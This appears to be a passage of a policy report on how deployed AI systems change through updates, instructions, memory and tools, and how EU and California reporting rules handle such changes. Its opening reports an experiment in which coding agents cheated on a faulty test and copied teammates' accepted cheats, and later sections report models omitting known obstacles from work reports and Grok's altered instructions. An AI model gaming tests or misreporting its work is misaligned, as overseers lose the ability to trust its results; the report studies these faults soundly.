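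When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, the agents could read a record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work, even though both groups had the same weights.

Adding a single sentence to the instructions also made cheating much more common. Vaid tested agents that worked alone and had no record to copy. Of those told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 out of 68 cheated, compared with four out of 68 without that sentence. The ban on cheating applied to both groups.

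Catching the cheats did not fully prevent further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheats still cheated. The rejected code showed these agents a method that got past the faulty test.

Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated on purpose. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

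The spread had limits. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule when they moved to a second problem. In another experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were much more likely to cheat again within the same conversation, but the effect nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the rates may differ in other work.

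### Two changes of instructions

In July 2025, xAI accidentally changed the instructions of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. According to the company's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to related software brought old instructions back into use at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day, before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot.

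The old instructions told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect statements, according to The Decoder. They also led it to copy the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones, and Grok published extremist replies. Musk blamed users, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The two explanations are compatible, since a chatbot that copies the tone of posts is easy to provoke.

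xAI repaired the fault without training. It removed the old code and published the new instructions. A week later, it edited Grok 4's instructions again after the chatbot had searched for Musk's opinions before answering some questions, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports.

A single employee can make such a change. In February 2025, one xAI employee added a line to Grok's instructions telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that users found the line in Grok's published instructions, and that xAI says it removed the line as soon as they pointed it out. Publishing the instructions exposed this change, but it would not necessarily expose an instruction that other software adds by mistake, as happened in July.

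OpenAI used new instructions to reduce a fault in November 2026. Its GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work, according to company safety documentation relayed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). For example, if an employee asked an agent with this fault to add up a year's sales and the March file was missing, the agent might add up the other 11 months and present the total as the figure for the year.

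OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that added instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. Because the instructions are in Codex rather than the model, a company that runs the same model in its own scaffold may still get incomplete reports unless it adds similar instructions.

### Who can make each change, and how soon it takes effect

Updating a model's weights normally requires the developer. More people can change the memory, tools and scaffolds around it, including integrators, which are companies that build somebody else's model into their own products.

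| Change | Who can make it | When it takes effect | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | Developer or integrator; users for their own work | From the next conversation, or sooner | Everyone who uses the product, or one user |
| New tool | Developer, integrator or user; some agents write their own | From the next task, or during the current one | Everyone with access to the tool |
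| More working time | Developer or integrator; users if the product has a setting for it | From the next task | Everyone on that setting |
| Stored notes | The system itself; users if they can edit its memory | When the system next reads the note | Everyone who shares that memory |
| Agents that share their work | Developer or integrator sets up the team; the agents then influence one another | From the next round of work | The team and anyone who relies on it |
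| Automatic rewriting of the scaffold | Developer or integrator starts it; the system makes the changes | During a task, or after a search of up to two weeks | Everyone who installs the result |

These changes can also build on one another. On Monday, an integrator might give a customer-service agent permission to issue refunds. By Tuesday, the agent may have noted that refunds earn good ratings, in a memory that other agents can read. The agents might then start giving unnecessary refunds, a policy nobody chose when the integrator added the tool.

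The number of people who can make a change also affects how easily anyone can reverse it. xAI ran Grok itself, so it could remove the bad instructions for all users at once. A developer that sells its model to hundreds of integrators can't edit their instructions or delete their agents' notes, and may not know that either has changed.

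## How much can a system change within each reporting window?

In 15 days, the longest reporting window, a product updated every five hours can go through 72 versions. Going by METR's measurements, steady progress makes the tasks that the best AI models can do about 12% longer over the same period. A fault that does harm once in a million uses can cause 1,500 harms in that time if people use the product 100 million times a day. Steady progress is the least worrying of the three, because one update can change a system more than months of steady progress would, and the harm from a faulty version adds up each day it stays in use.

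### The formulas

The number of versions that fit into a reporting window depends on how often the developer updates the system:

versions = window ÷ update interval

At one checkpoint every five hours, 15 days (360 hours) hold 360 ÷ 5 = 72 versions.

Steady growth depends on the doubling time, which is how long a capability takes to double. If w is the window and T is the doubling time, both in days:

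growth factor = 2^(w/T)

With a doubling time of 120 days, 15 days give 2^(15/120) = 1.09, or growth of about 9%. One day gives about 0.6%.

The harm from a fault depends on how many people use the product:

expected harms = uses per day × harms per use × days

A system with 100 million uses a day and one harm per million uses causes 100 harms in one day and 1,500 in 15 days. This assumes that the faulty version stays in use for the whole window and that the harm rate doesn't change.

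| Window | Where it applies | Versions, one every 5 hours | Growth, T = 120 days | Growth, T = 89 days | Growth, T = 45 days | Expected harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Imminent danger, US states | 4.8 | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 100 |
| 2 days | Critical infrastructure, EU | 9.6 | 1.2% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 200 |
| 3 days | New York and Illinois | 14.4 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 4.7% | 300 |
| 5 days | Cybersecurity breach, EU Code | 24 | 2.9% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 500 |
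| 10 days | Death, EU | 48 | 5.9% | 8.1% | 16.7% | 1,000 |
| 15 days | California; other serious incidents, EU | 72 | 9.1% | 12.4% | 26.0% | 1,500 |

The 120-day doubling time is a round number for illustration. The 89-day figure comes from METR, and the 45-day figure allows for a recent speed-up.

### What METR's doubling time measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures an AI agent's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a human professional would need. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating its chance of success to task length. The agent's "time horizon" is the length at which that chance is 50%. An agent with a five-hour horizon usually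 needs much less than five hours to complete a five-hour task, because agents tend to work several times faster than people.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that AI time horizons double every 89 days for models released since 2024, which would mean 12% growth in 15 days. The doubling time is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 196 days for those released since 2019, which would reduce the 15-day growth to 8% and 5%.

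In that analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of five hours and 20 minutes. If the best model on a given day has that horizon, then at a doubling time of 89 days, the best model a day later has a horizon about two and a half minutes longer. After 15 days, the difference is about 40 minutes.

These figures come from a line that METR fitted through successive models, ordered by release date, so they don't measure the progress of any one deployed system. A company that keeps using Claude Opus 4.5 with the same tools and instructions gets no benefit from the trend after 15 days, or after 150. It gets all the progress at once when it switches to a newer model.

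The doubling time seems fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would put growth over 15 days between about 11% and 14%. The time horizons of individual models are much less certain, because a systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

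Progress may have sped up since January. According to Mowshowitz (2026), METR estimates in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

Halving the 89 days gives a doubling time of about 45 days, or growth of 26% in 15 days. The whole range gives growth of about 16% to 42%. The conversion is rough because METR's estimate is based on an index of test results, not time horizons. Outsiders also can't fully check the estimate, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

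The length of tasks that AI agents can complete may grow more slowly in ordinary work than in tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly than METR's trend from June to October 2026. An estimate of 12% growth in 15 days may therefore be too high for a company's everyday tasks.

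Better measurements will be hard to get. METR considers its figures unreliable above 16 hours because it has too few tasks that long, and the best models are now near or beyond that limit. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the title of METR's November update that the capabilities that matter for AI research "are getting harder to measure".

### How often released models change

Cursor releases new versions of Composer every five hours at its fastest, so 72 versions is closer to a maximum than an average. Most products probably change far less often. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes in 189 endpoints, the connections through which other people's software uses a provider's models.

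The researchers sent each endpoint the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months and asked for one token in reply. The endpoint also returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary a little between identical requests, so the researchers compared the average of 24 readings with the average of the previous 24. A large jump suggested that the provider had changed something.

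Researchers found 37 suspected changes in a combined 42.8 years of observation, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, about one endpoint in 28 would change within 15 days. Composer is scheduled to change about 2,000 times as often.

The true gap may be smaller, because the researchers counted only large jumps to avoid false alarms and so probably missed some updates. Providers also often promise that the model behind an endpoint will stay the same, so endpoints are a poor guide to chatbots and other consumer products. On the other hand, some of the 37 jumps may have come from new hardware or software rather than a change to the model. The two providers that answered the researchers' questions would not give details.

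A fast schedule also makes it hard to test the version in use. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time horizon evaluation, partly because people have to check the results for cheating. If METR began evaluating a Composer checkpoint on the day of an incident, Cursor could release 33 to 67 newer ones before the result was ready. The evaluation would still help explain the incident, but it might not describe the model customers were using by then.

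### How many people a fault can reach

A hundred million uses a day is a modest assumption for a leading chatbot. ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* gives this as the latest daily figure OpenAI has disclosed. The number is probably higher now, because ChatGPT has grown from just over 700 million weekly users to more than a billion. If one message in a million led to harm, 2.5 billion messages a day would lead to 2,500 harms a day, or 37,500 in 15 days.

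The harm rate is much harder to establish. OpenAI has measured a related quantity, how often its models give undesired answers. Before releasing a model, OpenAI can have it respond to real past conversations and count the undesired answers. The company analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to test this method. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the method gave informative estimates for four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers made their predictions without seeing the later results.

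In a related study, OpenAI estimated real-world rates from roughly 200,000 conversations or more per model. If a fault occurred once in a million conversations, a sample of 200,000 would contain 0.2 cases on average and have about an 82% chance of containing none. A product with 100 million uses a day would reach a million uses in about 14 minutes.

An undesired answer also isn't the same as a harm, since the user may ignore bad advice. The harm rate therefore remains an assumption, along with several other inputs:

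| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time between Composer checkpoints | 5 hours | Cursor's own figure for its fastest pace |
| Changes per model endpoint | 0.86 a year | Outside measurement, may miss small changes |
| Doubling time | 89 days | METR's estimate from models released since 2024 |
| Doubling time after a speed-up | 45 days | Assumption, about half of 89 days |
| Uses per day | 100 million | Assumption, well below ChatGPT's traffic |
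| Harms per use | 1 in a million | Assumption |
| Time the fault stays in use | The whole window | Assumption |

### Steady growth and sudden steps

Suppose a chatbot causes 100 harms a day, and its harm rate rises in line with METR's 89-day doubling time. Nobody has shown that harm follows this trend. Over 15 days, the rise would add about 91 harms to the 1,500 expected at a constant rate. With a doubling time of 45 days, it would add about 187. If an update instead doubled the harm rate on the first day, it would add 1,500.

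New models also bring capability in steps. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. That is about 2.25 times the horizon of Opus 4.5. The number of days that steady growth needs to match a step is:

days = T × log₂(size of the step)

At a doubling time of 89 days, a 2.25-fold increase takes 104 days, nearly seven times the longest reporting window, but a customer who switched models on release day got that increase in an afternoon.

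The size of this step is very uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours, and at the low end the model would be no better than Opus 4.5. Cotra, who now works at METR, doesn't take the exact number literally, but the release made her doubt the forecast she published in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026.

A system can also change suddenly when its instructions change, as when xAI's accidental update made Grok publish extremist posts for 16 hours. Chauvin and colleagues count three cases in 2025 in which the version of Grok on X ran with altered instructions, which xAI blamed on rogue employees or a bad update. Three cases a year is about one in every eight 15-day periods. Such sudden changes are fairly rare even for a product with a poor record, and METR's trend can't be used to predict when one will happen.

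When a system changes in a single step, the whole change happens at the start of the reporting window, so a longer window does not make the change larger. With a longer window, more people may use a faulty version before an authority hears about it, though fewer will if the developer acts first. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o about five days after starting its release. If a fault causes 100 harms a day and the developer withdraws the version after five days, it causes about 500 harms whether the report was due after five days or 15.

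### The full delay and the final report

The reporting window is only part of the time between a change and a report. In the earlier example of a chatbot that began to recommend a dangerous mix of cleaning products, the first report arrived 67 days after the update. The Code of Practice's final report can come 60 days after resolution, which in another earlier example was 140 days after the developer learned of its model's involvement.

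| Period | Versions, one every 5 hours | Growth, T = 120 days | Growth, T = 89 days | Growth, T = 45 days | Expected harms if the fault persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days, from resolution to final report | 288 | 41% | 60% | 152% | 6,000 |
| 67 days, from update to first report | 322 | 47% | 69% | 181% | 6,700 |
| 140 days, from link to final report | 672 | 124% | 198% | 764% | 14,000 |

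Steady growth becomes significant over such periods. If the harm rate followed the 89-day trend, 67 days of growth would add about 2,100 harms to the 6,700. After 140 days, the best new models would have about three times the time horizon of the best models on the first day. An official could still learn how the incident happened from the final report, but would need to be careful about applying its findings to newer models.

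The figure of 6,000 harms in the 60 days after resolution assumes that the developer's repair fails and nobody notices. A working repair should prevent these harms.

The figure of 6,700 also doesn't fit the cleaning products example. At 100 harms a day, the first would probably occur within an hour, but in the example it took 10 days. One harm every 10 days would mean about seven in 67 days. The same delay can therefore mean seven harms or several thousand, depending mostly on the harm rate, which has the weakest evidence behind it.

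### Small updates and unused abilities

Most updates change little, so 72 versions don't amount to 72 serious changes. Jackson and colleagues write that training on customers' reactions is noisy and needs large batches of data to make progress. If the 2.28% rise in edits that customers kept took 72 checkpoints, each contributed about 0.03% on average.

But the number of versions does matter when small changes in the same direction add up. Composer once learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, and Cursor had to correct the reward. Suppose each checkpoint made such a model 1% less likely to edit code. An automated test of one checkpoint could easily miss this, but the model would make about 5% fewer edits after a day and about half as many after 15 days.

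Some versions are also much riskier than others. If one checkpoint in 1,000 has a serious fault that gets past the developer's tests, the chance of at least one such fault among 72 checkpoints is:

1 − 0.999^72 = 7%

A developer that makes one large release in the same 15 days runs an equal risk if that release has a 7% chance of a serious fault. An official can't tell from the number of versions which product is more dangerous without knowing how likely each version is to be faulty.

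A new ability also does no harm until somebody uses it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) sorted messages from a sample of new users into 53 kinds of task. After six months, users had tried about twice as many kinds as in their first four weeks. Most people may therefore not try a chatbot's new ability within 15 days of the update that adds it. But a change in how the chatbot answers ordinary questions reaches them the next time they open it, as the GPT-4o update did.

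People who want to misuse a new ability may find it much sooner. OpenAI left banned users out of its sample, so the six-month figure doesn't measure how quickly such people find new abilities. An agent could also start using a new tool on its next task, even if its user hasn't discovered it.

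## Must a developer tell anyone about the change itself?

A developer usually doesn't have to tell anyone about a change. It has to assess or disclose a change only if the change is large enough, and the developer is the first to judge that. Most single checkpoints and stored notes would probably fall below the threshold, so an authority may first learn of a harmful change from an incident report.

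### The most advanced models in the EU

Under the Code of Practice, a new checkpoint is normally another version of the same model, so it requires at most an update to the existing Model Report. The deadline for an update depends on who made the change. If a developer deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines its safety argument, it must repeat the full risk assessment and finish the updated report before releasing the new version. If it learns that an integrator has, for example, connected the model to hospital equipment, the European Commission's safety chapter allows "a reasonable amount of time" without specifying a number of days.

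The developer must get the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of final internal approval. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can take up to 15 business days, as long as it sends an interim report without delay. That is three weeks, so an incident report could reach the AI Office before the full description of the change that caused the incident.

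It can also be unclear when a release begins. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes how developers test updates on some users of a product already on sale. Such an A/B test could count as research, which the AI Act largely exempts, or as a release. If it counts as research, many people could use a changed model before the developer has to finish assessing it.

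Each Model Report must list the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would fail. For example, a developer might write that its argument assumes the model can't send emails without a person's approval. If the developer later removes that limit, it has to update the report. The report must also outline how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, so the AI Office may know that a developer trains its model continually without hearing about any particular checkpoint.

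Developers must also send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, even if no single change was large enough to require one. With a new checkpoint every five hours, that is one update for about every 876 checkpoints. A developer can skip the six-monthly update in three cases: the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, a more capable model will replace it on the market within a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than another.

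To use this last exemption, the developer compares the new model with a "safe reference model" that it knows well. The new model must not create any materially different way for serious harm to happen. It must score at most negligibly higher on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, and the developer must know of no other reason to expect a material increase in risk. The exemption also frees the developer from outside evaluation and from publishing a summary of the report, but the developer must still update the report after a change that undermines the safety argument.

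The reference model must have gone through a full risk assessment, unless it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. A developer whose system changes every few hours therefore can't approve a long series of checkpoints by comparing each one only with the checkpoint before it.

Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter tests, which can be automatic. It chooses what triggers these tests, for example the time since the last test, the amount of further training, the number of users or the addition of new tools. It must explain its choice in its safety framework, a company-wide policy that it reviews at least once a year. The Code sets no minimum frequency, so a developer could test every checkpoint or argue that monthly tests are enough.

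The developer must also monitor the model after release, using methods such as user feedback, rewards for people who find faults, and searches of public forums. This includes monitoring the model inside any product the developer builds on it and sells. OpenAI, for example, would have to monitor how its models behave in ChatGPT, but it may know little about an integrator's product.

Independent evaluators can find changes that the developer misses. The Code requires the developer to give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The developer normally can't hold back the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, but at Composer's pace, about 200 newer checkpoints could come out in that time.

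The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Developers have to publish summaries of their Model Reports only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. CSET criticises this limit for reducing outside scrutiny.

### High-risk systems in the EU

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must show in a "conformity assessment" that the system meets the AI Act's requirements, for example on accuracy and human oversight. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The European Commission's edition of the Act defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

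CERRE applies this definition to the example of a retailer that buys a program for ranking job applicants. If the retailer starts using the program to decide on promotions, feeds it staff attendance records and adds a tool that rates video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the program every year on recent applications, and the new version might treat some groups slightly worse. The retailer might also lower the score needed to reach the shortlist, which changes who gets an interview but not the code. Or the vendor might replace the general-purpose model inside the program with a newer one.

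In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on where to draw this line. A rough test from general EU product guidance is whether the change creates a new hazard or raises the risk beyond what the original assessment covered.

The European Commission's *Recital 128* makes an exception for systems that keep learning. Automatic changes in how such a system works are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start. For example, a provider might write that its program will retrain every week but will never reject qualified women more than 2% more often than qualified men. As long as the program stays within that limit, retraining needs no new assessment.

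Such a promise may be very difficult to keep. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) knew of no technique that would let a provider calculate in advance how far a given amount of further training would change a model's behaviour, and they doubted that one would appear soon. A provider can still set a limit and test each new version against it, but that shows only whether the tested versions stayed within the limit.

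The exception also gives providers a reason to describe future changes broadly. A provider that plans for many kinds of retraining in its first assessment does more work at the start but needs fewer new assessments later.

The Act's monitoring duty applies whether or not a change is substantial. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires a provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, following a plan that forms part of the system's technical documentation. Where relevant, the provider must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan, three months before the delayed rules start to apply to hiring and credit scoring.

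None of this necessarily requires a provider to tell an authority about a change. The provider of a hiring program can normally carry out the conformity assessment itself, and Article 72 doesn't require it to send its monitoring results to anyone. But providers must register high-risk systems in an EU database. A substantially modified system counts as new, so it should at least appear there.

### California

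SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report no later than the release of a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. All frontier developers must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played, though they may remove trade secrets.

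The law doesn't define "substantially modified". It sets no threshold for additional training or changes in test scores, and no rule for adding up small updates. It also leaves unclear whether giving a model a new tool or more time to work can count as a modification if its weights stay the same. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to disclose. Each company can therefore set its own threshold, so two companies could treat the same update differently.

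The law gives companies this discretion by design. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as letting companies design their own risk management while giving government bodies the means to check their claims. An official can check whether a company followed its published threshold, but has little basis in the law for calling that threshold too high.

SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from this use. The summary is due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and tells the office. The office could therefore learn about a model months before its release, but the summary doesn't have to list changes to the model.

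A separate California law, described by CalMatters, requires generative AI developers to publish information about their training data before they publicly release each substantial modification. That information could reveal that a company now trains on customers' conversations, but not what the model has learned from them.

### Three changes under each set of rules

The table shows how the rules apply to three changes in a system built on a frontier model. In these examples, the model's developer is large and has signed the Code. The column on high-risk systems is for a hiring program released after the rules for such systems take effect in December 2027.

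| Change | Code of Practice | AI Act, high-risk systems | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A new checkpoint every five hours** | Developer: new assessment and updated Model Report before release if the change undermines the safety argument; otherwise normally an update every six months for its most capable models | Provider: new conformity assessment before release if the change is substantial; none if it planned the change at the start | Developer: transparency report by the time of release if the version is "substantially modified" |
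| **A year of accumulated memory** | Developer: updated report within a reasonable time of learning that the notes undermine the safety argument; six-monthly updates as above | Provider: monitoring throughout; new assessment if the notes cause a substantial modification, with no clear date | Probably no duty |
| **A new tool added by an integrator** | Developer: updated report within a reasonable time of learning that the tool undermines the safety argument. Integrator: no duty | Integrator: new conformity assessment before use if the tool is a substantial modification | Probably no duty for either company |

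A single checkpoint would rarely require a notice under any of these rules, but the developer still has to decide whether each checkpoint does. With a new checkpoint every five hours, it would have to make that decision almost five times a day, and would probably use an automated test to do so.

The rules fit memory poorly because a system's memory can change without a new release. A developer can assess a memory feature before releasing it, but the system then accumulates notes on its own. Suppose a hiring assistant records which applicants each manager liked, and after a year it favours graduates of two universities. The provider may not notice unless it monitors that employer's copy of the assistant.

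It is also unclear whether the exception for learning systems covers such notes. The assistant is, in the recital's words, "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", so the exception probably applies if the provider planned for this. If the notes change the assistant in ways the provider did not plan for, they could amount to a substantial modification that neither the provider nor the employer chose to make.

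SB 53 applies to versions of a model, and a year of notes saved by an agent doesn't change the model itself. If the developer's own staff use an agent with a long memory, the summary of internal risks might cover it, but only if the developer has assessed the risk it poses.

Adding a new tool can move the duty from one company to another. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider in place of the original provider. If the retailer in the earlier example adds the video tool, it will probably have to assess the program again and report any serious incidents itself. This applies even if the retailer never sells the modified program, because the European Union (2024) also requires a new assessment when a modified system stays with its current user.

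The vendor must help by handing over technical documents, explaining known faults and giving access for testing, unless it clearly stated beforehand that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. CERRE finds no direct duty on the retailer to tell the vendor about the change, so the vendor could release its next update without knowing that the program now rates videos.

A company can also become a provider by giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, for example by using a general chatbot to build a tool that ranks job applicants. It is less clear whether the rule applies if staff only ask the chatbot to summarise applications. The rule fits even less well if an agent starts comparing applicants on its own during a broader task, because no company has decided to use it for hiring.

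Integrators seldom take on the duties of a general-purpose model provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses a threshold of one third of the original training compute, above which a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new one. If the original training took 3 × 10^25 operations, the company would have to use about 10^25 for its modification. Adding a tool requires no training. Even above the threshold, the company's duties cover only its modification, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*.

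### Too many notices, or too few

The best argument for high thresholds is that full assessments take far longer than many updates. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of serious risks. A developer that releases a checkpoint every five hours could release 134 in those four weeks. If each one needed a full assessment first, the developer would have to stop training on live use or slow it greatly.

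Notices without assessments would take less work to prepare, but one product on this schedule would require 1,752 of them a year, and ten products would require 48 a day. Officials would have to find the few dangerous changes among thousands of harmless ones, and the notices might not help, since developers often don't know which changes are dangerous.

CERRE also warns that a very broad definition of substantial modification could discourage companies from improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from lighter duties, supported CERRE's project or gave input to it, but the concern is reasonable. A company that had to repeat its assessment before every change might leave a known fault in place for weeks. The Code largely avoids this problem because a repair that makes a model safer doesn't normally undermine the safety argument.

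California's lawmakers deliberately chose light regulation. The governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and a California State Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach" focused on transparency.

The main argument against high thresholds is that small changes add up, as in the earlier example of a model that became 1% less likely to edit code with each checkpoint. A developer that compares each checkpoint only with the one before it might never see a change large enough to report.

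European rules provide a way to catch small changes that add up. The Code's test concerns the safety argument in the latest Model Report, and the test for high-risk systems refers to the first conformity assessment, so in both cases the developer should compare the new version with one it has fully assessed. SB 53 has no such baseline. Even in Europe, the comparison helps only if the developer makes it often enough, and CERRE acknowledges that a series of individually minor updates could undermine the rules.

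A change to one AI system can also affect others. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of an operation and others to suggest anaesthetic doses and to raise the alarm if a patient gets worse. The provider of the first system improves its estimates for elderly patients, as it had planned from the start, so no new assessment is necessary. But the other systems are still set up for the old scores, and the alarm might now react too late for some patients, although nobody has changed it. Article 72 requires providers to study such interactions where relevant, but each provider sees only some of the systems involved.

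A threshold also fails if the developer misjudges the change, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The Code did not exist yet, but under its terms OpenAI would probably have seen no reason to update its Model Report before the release. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so the faulty version might have been gone before an updated report was due.

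## What can a report still prevent once it arrives?

An incident report that arrives on day 15 seldom stops the harm it describes. By then the developer has usually known about the harm for days, and it can withdraw a faulty version faster than an authority can order it to. The report is more likely to prevent a repeat at the same developer, warn other developers and possible victims, or inform later rules. Those effects depend on details that the first report may leave out and on evidence that changes to the system may already have overwritten.

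### Stopping harm that is still under way

A report filed on day 15 can stop harm only if the harm is still going on, the developer can't or won't stop it alone, and the recipient can. These conditions rarely all hold, because the reporting window normally opens when the developer learns that its system was involved, and the developer can act on that knowledge the same day. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, without an order from any authority. Hugging Face removed the intruding agents from its systems before it knew whose they were.

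A developer can therefore prevent most of the further harm by acting on its own discovery instead of waiting for an authority to respond to its report. At the rate assumed earlier of 100 harms a day, a developer that rolls back one day after its discovery allows 100 further harms, while one that waits for an authority's order on day 22 allows 2,200.

The duty to report may still speed up the repair. Under the Code of Practice, developers must state in their first report what they have done or plan to do in response, which gives managers a reason to act before filing it. This effect is plausible, but too few reports are known for anyone to measure it.

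A report matters more when the developer can't repair the damage alone. If an AI agent has changed medicine orders at a hospital, the developer can shut the agent down, but only the hospital can check what each patient received. A report also matters when the developer doesn't want to act, because an authority can overrule the developer. The developer may be reluctant because withdrawing a product costs sales, or because its engineers believe that something else caused the harm.

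### After a report under Article 73

For high-risk systems, Article 73 in the European Commission's online edition of the Act sets out what follows a report. If the provider uses the whole 15 days, the steps are:

1. On day 15, the provider reports to the market surveillance authority.
2. The authority notifies the Commission immediately, whether or not it has taken action itself. If the incident breached fundamental rights, it also informs the national bodies that protect those rights.
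3. The provider investigates, assesses the risk and takes corrective action.
4. By day 22, seven days after receiving the report, the authority takes "appropriate measures".

These measures come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), a general law on product checks that also covers goods such as toys. The authority must first assess the nature and likelihood of the hazard. If the product presents a serious risk, the authority must prohibit its sale or, when nothing else would remove the risk, have it withdrawn or recalled. Inspectors can demand technical documents, enter business premises unannounced, and buy a product under a false identity to take it apart.

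The seven-day limit conflicts with another part of that law. Before an authority orders a measure, it must give the company at least 10 working days (about 14 calendar days) to respond. If the authority invited a response on the day the report arrived, it could act on day 29 at the earliest, a week after its own deadline. The authority can act without waiting for a response if the matter is too urgent, for example because people's health is at risk, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the order.

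An authority with an incomplete first report might reasonably decide that it doesn't yet know enough to ban a product. The words "appropriate measures" seem to allow that. No authority has much experience with the limit, because Article 73 applies to almost nobody before December 2027.

A provider on Cursor's five-hour schedule could release 33 checkpoints in the authority's seven days, so an order that named only the faulty version would be out of date. The authority would do better to describe the behaviour. For example, it could bar a hiring program from rejecting applicants automatically until the provider shows that the current version treats men and women alike.

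### The Commission's powers over advanced models

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for the most advanced general-purpose models, and it can proceed in steps. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, it can request documents and other information from the developer. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting the European AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. *Article 93* lets the Commission request that the developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article uses the word "request", but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these as actions the office can require.

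The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before any of these steps. During talks about measures, the developer may offer to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make that commitment binding. None of the three articles sets a deadline for the Commission, so Article 73's seven-day limit has no equivalent here.

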